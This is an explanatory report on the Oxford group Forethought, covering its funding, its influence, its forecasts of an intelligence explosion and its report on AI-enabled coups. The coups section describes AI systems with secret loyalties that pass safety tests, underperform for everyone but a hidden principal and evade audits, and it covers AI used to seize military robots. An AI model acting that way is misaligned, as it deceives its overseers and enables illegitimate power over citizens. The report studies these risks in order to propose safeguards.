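# Forethought: Oxford research on preparing for an intelligence explosion

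## The organisation: origins, staff, funding and influence

Forethought is a small nonprofit research organisation in Oxford, England. Its staff study how society should handle a fast transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The group started in mid-2024 and launched publicly in March 2025. Its best-known research is about the speed of AI progress, the risk that a few people could use AI to seize power, and the quality of the long-term future.

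The prospect of an intelligence explosion motivates most of this work. This is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of AI progress happen in months or less. GovAI's policy briefing *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes the mechanism. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so handing the work to AI could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and these systems would then help to build better successors. Forethought's *About us* forecasts that the wider result would be a century's worth of technological progress within years.

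Many researchers who take this prospect seriously work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Their main fear is AI takeover, in which AI systems acting on their own goals seize lasting control. *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. Forethought's researchers also treat takeover as a serious risk, but they argue that an intelligence explosion would bring many other problems at the same time, such as new weapons of mass destruction, automated armies and the question of what rights to give digital beings. They think far too few people work on these problems.

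The group calls its field macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale questions matter most for humanity's long-run prospects and how to act on them. Much of the field draws on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

### Origins and principles

Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar announced Forethought, which they had cofounded, on 11 March 2025. They built it out of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, an older project that had also involved MacAskill, so that they would have working operations from the start. They kept the name after considering about 500 alternatives and finding none they preferred. The group published its founding paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), on the same day as the announcement.

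MacAskill is the best known of the four. Forethought's staff biography, *William MacAskill*, lists an associate professorship in moral philosophy at Oxford before the move and several books, including *What We Owe The Future*. MacAskill also cofounded 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other organisations in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it.

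The founders modelled Forethought on the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Nick Bostrom and others did early work on existential risk, and on the Worldview Investigations team at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. They took high intellectual standards, a strong core team and a focus on big questions from both. Neither group still exists, which the founders thought left a gap.

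In *Donate*, Forethought makes a historical case to donors for filling this gap. Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano wrote about AI risk when hardly anyone else did, and a field grew from their work. Forethought expects similar research to spread faster now, because people in the US government, AI companies and regulators already want to hear it. The precedent is real, but Forethought chose it after the fact, and nobody has counted the speculative research programmes of the same period that led nowhere.

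Forethought launched with four principles. It would stay small and hire slowly, from the few people with the best records on hard questions about AI futures. It would write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government ("communicate to the nerds", in the founders' phrase) and leave direct work with policymakers to others. Staff should judge ideas by their plausibility and importance, however odd they sound. Forethought would take no institutional position, and senior researchers would choose their own topics and publish freely. A Forethought paper therefore gives its authors' views, which colleagues may not share.

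Forethought has loosened the second principle. By the autumn of 2025 it had taken on Stefan Torges to turn research into action, and a job advertisement, Forethought's *(Senior) Research Fellow*, described a planned "impact team" that would work on company and government policy and help set up new organisations. In 2026, according to Forethought's *Careers*, one staff member was giving AI companies feedback on their policies and working with think tanks on draft legislation.

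### Staff and working culture

In autumn 2025 Forethought had nine people, six of them researchers. A year later its team list had 13 names. MacAskill and Davidson are senior research fellows. Mia Taylor, James Tillman, Hazel Browne, Zach Stein-Perlman and Avi Parrack are research fellows, and John Bridge and Rose Hadshar are researchers. Dalton is the director, Sidhu-Brar runs operations, Lexi Scholefield is chief of staff and Torges heads strategic initiatives.

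The list was already slightly out of date. In the notes to a podcast episode of 10 November 2026, published in its newsletter, *ForeWord*, the group wrote that Parrack "was a researcher at Forethought". Earlier in the year Forethought had introduced Parrack as a current researcher, a physics doctoral student at Stanford and the lead author of its report on data centres in orbit. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the founding paper with MacAskill, is missing from the October list. His speaker's biography for a Harvard event in April 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse*, gave Forethought as his employer, so he probably left the staff between April and October.

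Researchers can work from Oxford, Berkeley in California, or remotely. The main weekly event is a seminar day in Oxford, when staff and visitors work through confusing questions at a whiteboard or comment on a draft together. UK salaries in the 2025 hiring round were £130,000 to £150,000 for senior research fellows and £80,000 to £105,000 for research fellows.

During that round, several staff members wrote publicly about the job. One researcher, about a year in, praised the management, the freedom to choose projects and the protection from pressure to write about whatever was topical, but found the team's range of worldviews too narrow. The researcher thought much of the work started from a picture of AI shared by a small cluster of thinkers outside the group, partly because staff deferred to them. The researcher also thought people tended to reason in terms of welfare and utility, with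 less room for rights, virtues or relationships. A colleague agreed that most of the team held similar views but doubted that deference was the reason. A newer recruit from an experimental background worried about an echo chamber and missed being corrected by experiments. MacAskill wished the team had more people with detailed empirical knowledge, and pointed to current disagreements within it over takeover risk, pauses in AI development and the rights of AI systems.

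People who share starting assumptions will often reach the same conclusions, so agreement between several Forethought papers is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be. The group has tried to recruit people who think differently, but the researcher who pressed hardest for a wider range of views is not on the October 2026 team list.

Outside the three main bodies of research, the staff work on AI tools that would help people reason and coordinate, which Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed on a Forethought podcast in April 2026. They have also studied deals with AI systems that might lower the risk of takeover, and the honesty policy a company would need for an AI to believe its offers. Other papers cover space governance and international questions. One from May 2026, listed on the EA Forum's *Forethought* page, is a plan for middle-sized powers to avoid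 "getting trounced" in an intelligence explosion.

### Money

Two wealthy donors paid for the launch. Their money covered the group at its original size until about March 2026, and the founders asked for another $1–2 million to hire, find more donors and secure two years of funding.

By late 2025 the sums had grown. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives two budgets for 2026 and the amount the group still had to raise under each to fund itself until June 2027.

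| | 2026 budget | Full-time staff | Sum sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $4.1 million | 12.93 | $2.4 million |
| Expansion | $5.1 million | 16.02 | $3.9 million |

Either way, each post costs a little under $320,000, including programmes and overheads. Existing funds would last until mid-December 2026 on the baseline budget.

Two of the main grant advisers in this area, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, had evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors. Coefficient's recommendation did not bring money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and historically Coefficient's main source of funds. Answering questions about Forethought in November 2025, Dalton understood that Coefficient had checked and that the group was not a good fit for Good Ventures' "specific preferences at the moment", but could not say why. That left private donors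 who share the group's outlook, few of whom give enough to fill the gap easily. In the same appeal, Dalton called the organisation a good bet but a "high variance" one, because it was young, its research depended on occasional big successes, and there was no clear way to estimate its impact even roughly.

One reader asked whether Forethought would take donations from employees of companies building artificial general intelligence. Sidhu-Brar replied that it was "very happy" to at the current margin, while monitoring what share of its income they made up, but gave no ceiling for that share. The question matters more for Forethought than for most charities because it advises AI companies, and its research on coups treats the leaders of those companies as people who might seize power.

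Forethought is a non-profit company. The founders chose not to make it a UK charity, partly to reduce administrative work. British donors have been able to give tax-efficiently through Giving What We Can since December 2025.

When Forethought applied to Manifund, a website where donors and grantmakers fund projects in public, it reported a larger total of $5.2 million from private donors and institutions over the previous twelve months. The application dates from about December 2025, so that total doesn't cover 2026. Indirect evidence suggests that Forethought found enough money to carry on in 2026, though perhaps less than it asked for. It was advertising an operations job in August, and in October it listed 13 staff, close to the baseline plan and three short of the expansion plan. It was still publishing new research and podcasts in mid-November, a month before the baseline money was due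 to end.

Its researchers have also begun to advise wealthy people on giving. In the Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor discuss spending charitable money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, and why rich donors should consider delegating much of their giving.

### Influence and criticism

Forethought published more than 20 papers in its first year and reports over 100,000 views of its research. It also claims that this research has led to several changes.

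The easiest claim of influence to check concerns 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranks the world's problems for people who want to work on them. Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours named its research as one of the main influences on the new ranking, in which extreme power concentration stands second. In June 2026 the 80,000 Hours site did list extreme power concentration directly after power-seeking AI systems, and its "emerging priorities" included digital minds and space governance, both Forethought subjects. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), by 80,000 Hours, attributes part of the reshuffle to a wish for simplicity and to a new strategic approach, so Forethought's research was at most one cause among several. The influence is clear enough, but the two organisations have close ties. MacAskill cofounded 80,000 Hours, and Rose Hadshar of Forethought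 wrote its profile on extreme power concentration, according to 80,000 Hours' *Narrations*.

A bolder claim is that Forethought's research "led to the creation of" the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture fund founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. The fund makes first investments of $100,000, according to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston says it aims to help founders build products for a future in which AI is both powerful and aligned with human interests. He gives a motive in *How profits can drive AI safety*, an essay in Transformer, where he argues that technology investors dismiss anyone who worries about safety as an enemy of progress, and that the way to change their minds is to make safety profitable. Forethought's researchers had called for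 faster development of protective AI tools, so their work may have influenced him, but his stated motive does not prove that it did.

Forethought says its researchers have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment with more than 100 authors. It does not say who contributed or to which part, so the claim is hard to judge. There is better evidence for its work with AI companies. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, commented on the Manifund application that Forethought had been among the biggest influences on his research and had opened up areas he had not considered.

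Forethought prints four endorsements for donors, all from people close to it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, says he would probably want a job there if he did not have his own organisation. Zach Freitas-Groff works at Longview, which recommends the group to donors. Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy and now at Anthropic, is one of its named collaborators. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is quoted as saying that Forethought "does great work". He was more guarded in his full comment, written to explain a Manifund grant. He said he had "not personally engaged much" with the research and was relying on the good opinion of people he respects, though he thought its work on coups had been somewhat influential.

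Criticism from outside is scarcer. The most pointed came in about October 2026, in a comment on the same Manifund application. The commenter, Serhat, had read several of the papers and thought their conclusions were stronger than the evidence supported. Serhat noted that one of the estimates that matter most for an intelligence explosion has a range that includes both an explosion and no explosion. Serhat also objected that the coups report describes plausible threats without evidence of how likely each one is, or a way to test whether the safeguards work, and that citations, podcast views and standing among like-minded researchers do not show that any risk has fallen.

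Forethought had already conceded some of this. Its list of likely causes of failure includes choosing the wrong questions or frames, producing good ideas that nobody acts on, and being too slow if very capable AI arrives soon. Serhat asked more demanding questions about which independently verifiable outcomes would show that the research is working, and which findings would persuade the group that a major part of its agenda was wrong.

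## Could AI compress a century of progress into a decade?

In Forethought's founding paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast that once AI can do the work of human researchers, technology will probably advance as far in ten years as it did in the past hundred. They start from two growth rates. The research effort of the world's scientists and engineers grows by about 4% a year, while that of AI systems, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, grows about 25-fold a year.

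The figure of 25 comes from multiplying two trends. Each year, companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Companies can therefore run about 25 times as many equally able copies each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard the figure as low because it doesn't include improvements in ability from one generation of models to the next.

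While AI does only a small share of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total. At parity, when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. In March 2025 the two authors thought parity likely within two decades and possible well within one.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as a field uses up its easy ones and because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard model from growth economics and find that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow 600-fold over those ten years, nearly doubling every year.

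Even their conservative scenario far exceeds this. In it, power shortages stop training runs from growing as soon as AI reaches parity, other trends slow by about 30%, and AI does not set off a feedback loop of self-improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten million-fold in a decade, which the model converts into more than 300 years of progress at today's pace. In their aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year.

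The step from thinking to technology is weaker. Drug trials take years, and laboratories need equipment and people to run it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a century of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for slower areas. AI systems could also do the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most useful experiments, and robots could later carry them out. To allow for the remaining delays, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the growth in the conservative scenario.

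The paper assumes that allowance, though, rather than deriving it from data. If a field needs a certain number of slow experiments to advance, extra thinking stops helping at some point. The answer also depends on what counts as a century of progress, since a decade with a century's worth of new mathematics and little new medicine would not look much like the last hundred years. The paper claims only that a century in a decade is "more likely than not", on the condition that countries do not agree to slow down.

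### Grand challenges and the case for starting early

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not think any faster, and elections, treaties and court cases would take about as long as they do now.

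The paper calls the most important problems of such a period "grand challenges", meaning developments that force consequential decisions which are hard to reverse. They include AI takeover, new weapons, extreme concentration of power, the locking-in of one group's values, the rights and welfare of digital minds, and claims to resources in space. As an example of new weapons, one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. The paper also predicts that competition will reward whoever takes the most risks with safety, and that AI persuasion will damage public debate. The list also includes opportunities that society might miss, such as shared abundance, and developments that nobody has yet imagined.

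Even someone who accepts all this might think that only alignment is worth working on now. If superintelligence is misaligned, it would take over and the other problems would no longer matter, and if it is aligned, it could solve them better than people can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. They think it makes little sense to search by hand for new drugs just before AI transforms drug discovery, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late. But they give three reasons why other problems cannot wait.

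Some challenges arise before superintelligence can help with them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and any later superintelligence would then belong to that group.

Some chances to act disappear early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and the last major space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties and institutions take years to build. Bargains between rivals are also easier while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

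Finally, acting now can change when and how people use AI help. Governments could remove the procurement and privacy rules that keep officials from using the best models. Companies could decide whether an AI adviser flatters a politician or challenges bad ideas, and whether the public can use it.

These arguments are persuasive for treaties and seizures of power, where delay clearly closes off options. They are less persuasive for questions such as the rights of digital minds, where a rule written before people understand the issue could itself be hard to undo.

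### The software intelligence explosion

The conservative scenario leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines one form of this, a software intelligence explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. This form could move fastest because it needs no new chip factories.

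The process begins with ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), systems that can do all AI research and development without people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough chips to train a leading model in early 2025 could have used them to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. The efficiency of AI software was already doubling about every six months, and they guess that ASARA would cut this to a month or two.

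Better software means more and better AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. What happens next depends on the balance between these two effects. Eth and Davidson measure it with the returns to software R&D, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles.

To double software quality, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is only about 1.4 if r is 2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI workforce grows in proportion to software quality, so it has also doubled, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two take this long:

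| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

With r at 2, the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. In reality, r would fall towards zero as software neared its physical limits. If r is below 1, progress slows over time but could still be quick at first. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and software improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

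Since ASARA does not exist yet, Eth and Davidson estimate r from human research, by comparing growth in the number of researchers with growth in efficiency. The best data come from the research group Epoch, whose central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the figure to between 1 and 4, because efficiency data miss many gains in ability. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more chips to experiment with. That range allows for either an explosion or a fizzle, as the critic on Manifund pointed out.

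### How big an explosion?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this reasoning into a simulation. They define ASARA more exactly, as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation has three main inputs:

- The initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves once ASARA is at work. They use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, drawn partly from surveys of AI researchers.
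- The value of r when ASARA arrives. They use 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software. They assume that efficiency could still improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten, equal to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress.

They also add an exponent, p, to the formula for doubling times to reflect the diminishing returns to adding researchers. The formula becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Under their median assumptions, p is about 0.3. If r is 2, each doubling is then only 10% shorter than the last, compared with 29% under the simple formula.

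Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. They estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years. For the same gains within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. They think 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach without a radically new approach to AI.

These probabilities are much less reliable than they look. The median for r starts from Epoch's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden double it because better training also makes models more capable, raise it again for improvements made after training, and then lower it three times to arrive at 1.2. Without the doubling, the same steps would give a median well below 1, and progress would typically slow down after the initial jump. Their evidence for the doubling comes from small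 machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

They acknowledge this and call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". It assumes smooth trends, does not describe how AI systems would improve software, and relies on guesswork, especially about how far away the limits are. It also assumes that companies never pause to check what their systems are doing. However, the model holds chips fixed, which leads it to underestimate progress, because companies would almost certainly keep buying more.

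### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that experiments need computing power, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also design better experiments, catch bugs beforehand and stop unpromising runs early.

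The strength of this reply depends on the assumption in Davidson and Houlden's model that extra research labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, though at a worsening rate. If labour substitutes for chips less well than that, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast research can go, however many AI researchers there are. Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software explosion could last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

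The largest models take months to train, which could also slow an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson respond that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and still train models with ten times the effective computing power. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Davidson and Houlden found much the same when they added retraining to their simulation.

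MacAskill and Moorhouse also list a shortage of data among the possible limits on larger training runs. AI systems can already produce some high-quality training data themselves. People also learn from far less data than models do. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person learns from roughly a billion data points by the age of 30. Much more efficient learning is therefore possible, but AI researchers might not find the method quickly.

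Forethought's James Tillman points out that some algorithms pay off only at large scale. If many past advances were of this kind, researchers kept finding easy improvements because each new generation of chips made more of them possible. With chips fixed, those easy improvements would run out. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered their estimate of r from about 3 to 1.7 to account for this effect. They based that adjustment on the gap between two measures of progress in image recognition, but they concede that neither measure really holds the scale of hardware fixed, so this reply is the weakest of those to the four objections.

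### The evidence from 2026

Both software papers had to extrapolate from human research, but by late 2026 there was some direct evidence from inside an AI company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and saw no bottleneck that would soon stop the trend.

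Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, which much real research lacks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

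Anthropic's own figures support this. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. MacAskill and Moorhouse had suggested that society agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. The six-month rise is steep enough to take seriously, although leading research under supervision is not the same as automating the labour.

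Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. However, in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The index is better evidence than his more recent remark. At the least, a doubling at Anthropic does not establish a doubling across the industry.

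This mainly concerns how soon AI will automate AI research. Whether progress would then keep accelerating is a separate question, and readers of the same METR report disagree about it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its review, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about the threshold. It concludes that models from July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning line, and agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

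The value of r is meant to show whether Cotra's "if" holds. A tool can double the speed of research once and then add nothing more. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore breaks the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the METR report shows about each.

The first stage runs from better models to more AI research labour. Davidson changed his mind most about this stage, because about two years of progress in capabilities had produced far more useful labour than he expected. The second stage runs from more labour to more total research effort, and a shortage of chips would weaken it. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps. The doubling does not test the milder view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and it barely addresses Tillman's worry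 about scale. The last stage runs from research effort back to better models. Davidson thinks this stage is a bit stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier.

Davidson now expects full automation much sooner and considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, though he says it "could still go either way". That seems right, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period METR studied, so the data can't be used to work out the value of r with chips fixed. Studying a company whose AI workforce grew while its chips did not would be a better test, but no leading company has a commercial reason to run that experiment.

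## Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, so even a dictator can lose power when enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check on power, because a leader could use AI systems to do the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

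In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson gave the example of military officers in Ghana who took power but later handed it back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society disliked how they governed. He thinks that with powerful enough AI, such a regime might be able to replace the people who stopped cooperating.

An AI-enabled coup is the illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group using advanced AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. In April 2025 they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly exist within five or ten years.

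They also expect such a coup to have worse and longer-lasting results than an ordinary one. The new ruler could replace even close allies with AI systems and use those systems to stay in power indefinitely. If the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, its leaders might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

### What makes a coup easier

One of the three risk factors the report describes is an AI workforce loyal only to the head of an institution. In one scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential orders first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the plan go ahead. Presidents and chief executives can do this openly because they have real authority and can give respectable reasons for wanting obedient systems.

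It is also hard to say whom an AI should obey when the law is unclear or two authorities disagree about it. A war or other emergency would leave little time to settle the question. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might allow the military to program robot soldiers simply to follow the president, whereas human soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and strongly opposed to breaking the law.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, meaning that they covertly serve a person or group against their stated purpose. For example, a military AI might pass all its safety tests while serving an executive at the company that developed it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system such a loyalty without anyone noticing. They expect this to become easier as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people will watch the work.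 Each generation of systems will also help to build the next, so a secret loyalty could persist for years before the systems reach a government or an army. Auditors might miss it if they had weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, or too little access to its models and training data.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs could leave only a few companies able to compete, a software intelligence explosion could suddenly put one of them far ahead, and a government could merge them all into a single project. Access could narrow inside each company too. Managers have good safety reasons to keep dangerous models away from the public and most employees, but a chief executive might demand an exemption. In another of the report's scenarios, a president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking systems to themselves. When the legislature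 resists, the president uses these systems to take over military robots and impose martial law.

The three reinforce one another. A workforce of obedient AI systems could carry out tampering that human engineers would refuse or report, and exclusive access to the best AI would help hide the tampering from auditors. Systems with a secret loyalty could then underperform for everyone except the person they secretly serve, which would make access more exclusive. The report illustrates this with the fictional head of a US government project who replaces the researchers with loyal AI systems. The head's hidden influence spreads into military drones and tanks, and robots surround the White House when the president escalates a foreign conflict.

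### Routes to power

The newest routes to seizing power involve military AI. An army might build its AI systems to obey one person, or buy systems with a secret loyalty. Someone with superior hacking tools might take control of the army's systems. Even if the state's army used no AI, a company with many automated factories could quickly and secretly build an army of its own.

A plotter could seize power without the support of most of the armed forces. On AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting each other. Coup leaders therefore try to make victory look certain, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals support them. Soldiers who dislike the new leader may stay quiet because they don't know how many others feel the same. Davidson thinks 10% of an automated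 force could be enough if it were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider coups that don't need robot soldiers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, a plotter who controlled it could tell them all at once that the coup already had broad support.

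Elected leaders can also erode a democracy by removing checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. AI could help them plan campaigns, find legal loopholes and watch opponents. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against rivals. Replacing officials with AI systems loyal to the leader would be especially dangerous in bodies such as electoral commissions. A government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, much as oil revenue makes some governments less accountable.

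The report names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. Company leaders are best placed to build secret loyalties into AI systems. Heads of state are best placed to demand obedient systems or to weaken a democracy from within. Davidson thinks such executive coups are a realistic worry even without AI, and more likely than military coups, which hardly ever happen in mature democracies.

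### Safeguards and their costs

The report's first safeguard is a set of rules for the legitimate use of AI. AI companies would write these rules into their contracts with governments and into their model specs, the documents that describe how their systems should behave. Governments would adopt rules for their own use of AI. The report proposes a general rule that AI should follow the law, and it also makes a proposal for each route.

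| Route | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one person | No individual can command enough military AI to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Armies use systems from several independent AI projects |
| Hacking of military AI | Defenders get the best hacking systems first, to find and fix weaknesses |
| A secret private army | Government bodies oversee AI weapons development |
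| Conventional coups and erosion of democracy | Government AI does not serve partisan interests |

Those who adopt these rules would lose some convenience and power. Companies would have to sell systems that sometimes refuse instructions, and cautious rules could make those systems less useful. Generals might have to get several people to approve an order. A president would give up the chance to have a fully obedient civil service. Forethought's researchers are unsure which rules would work best, partly because some steps towards a coup are legal and look much like ordinary lobbying or security research. It is also hard to decide how an AI should respond to requests for help in gaining power.

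The next safeguards are technical measures that enforce the rules, and AI companies would have to do most of this work. They would test whether their systems ever help with a coup, log how people use them, and let independent auditors check them for secret loyalties. They would also divide control of the development process between teams and have several people review the code. Security would have to hold even against the chief executive. These measures could slow research and create legal risk, so Forethought wants researchers to find versions with fewer of these drawbacks before anyone needs them. Governments could make the measures a condition of their contracts or require them by law.

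Finally, the report recommends spreading access and oversight among several groups. Companies would tell employees, auditors, government officials and legislators what their most capable systems can do, including those used only internally. They would also share most capabilities widely and protect whistleblowers. Companies would lose secrecy and some of their commercial lead, and wider access to hacking or weapons systems could help terrorists or foreign enemies. The report therefore recommends keeping military systems restricted but having several government bodies oversee them.

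Governments would have to build technical expertise and avoid merging all AI development into one project unless other risks made that necessary. Avoiding a merger could also have drawbacks, since a single project might reduce racing between companies and better protect its models from theft.

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might remove these safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that no government can change a company's contract terms alone, and that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came up. They also think even powerful people have reason to support the safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. These replies are more convincing for company executives than for heads of state. A government can inspect and punish a company, but only courts, legislators, officials and perhaps the companies themselves can restrain a president.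 A president who is eroding democracy will already be trying to weaken these checks.

### What has happened since

In late 2025, Forethought said it would follow up by supporting technical research on detecting secret loyalties and helping companies add protection against tampering to their security standards. It planned to hand its work on military command structures over to organisations better placed to do it. It was also advising companies on their model specs.

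Research on secret loyalties has progressed. In January 2026, Forethought's rough note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggested research to stop attackers from corrupting training data. Later that year, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argued that technical researchers should make the problem a priority. The paper reports that researchers can already give openly available models simple secret loyalties that escape audits based only on the models' outputs. It also cites a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which is a real-world warning sign but far less serious than a model secretly plotting on someone's behalf.

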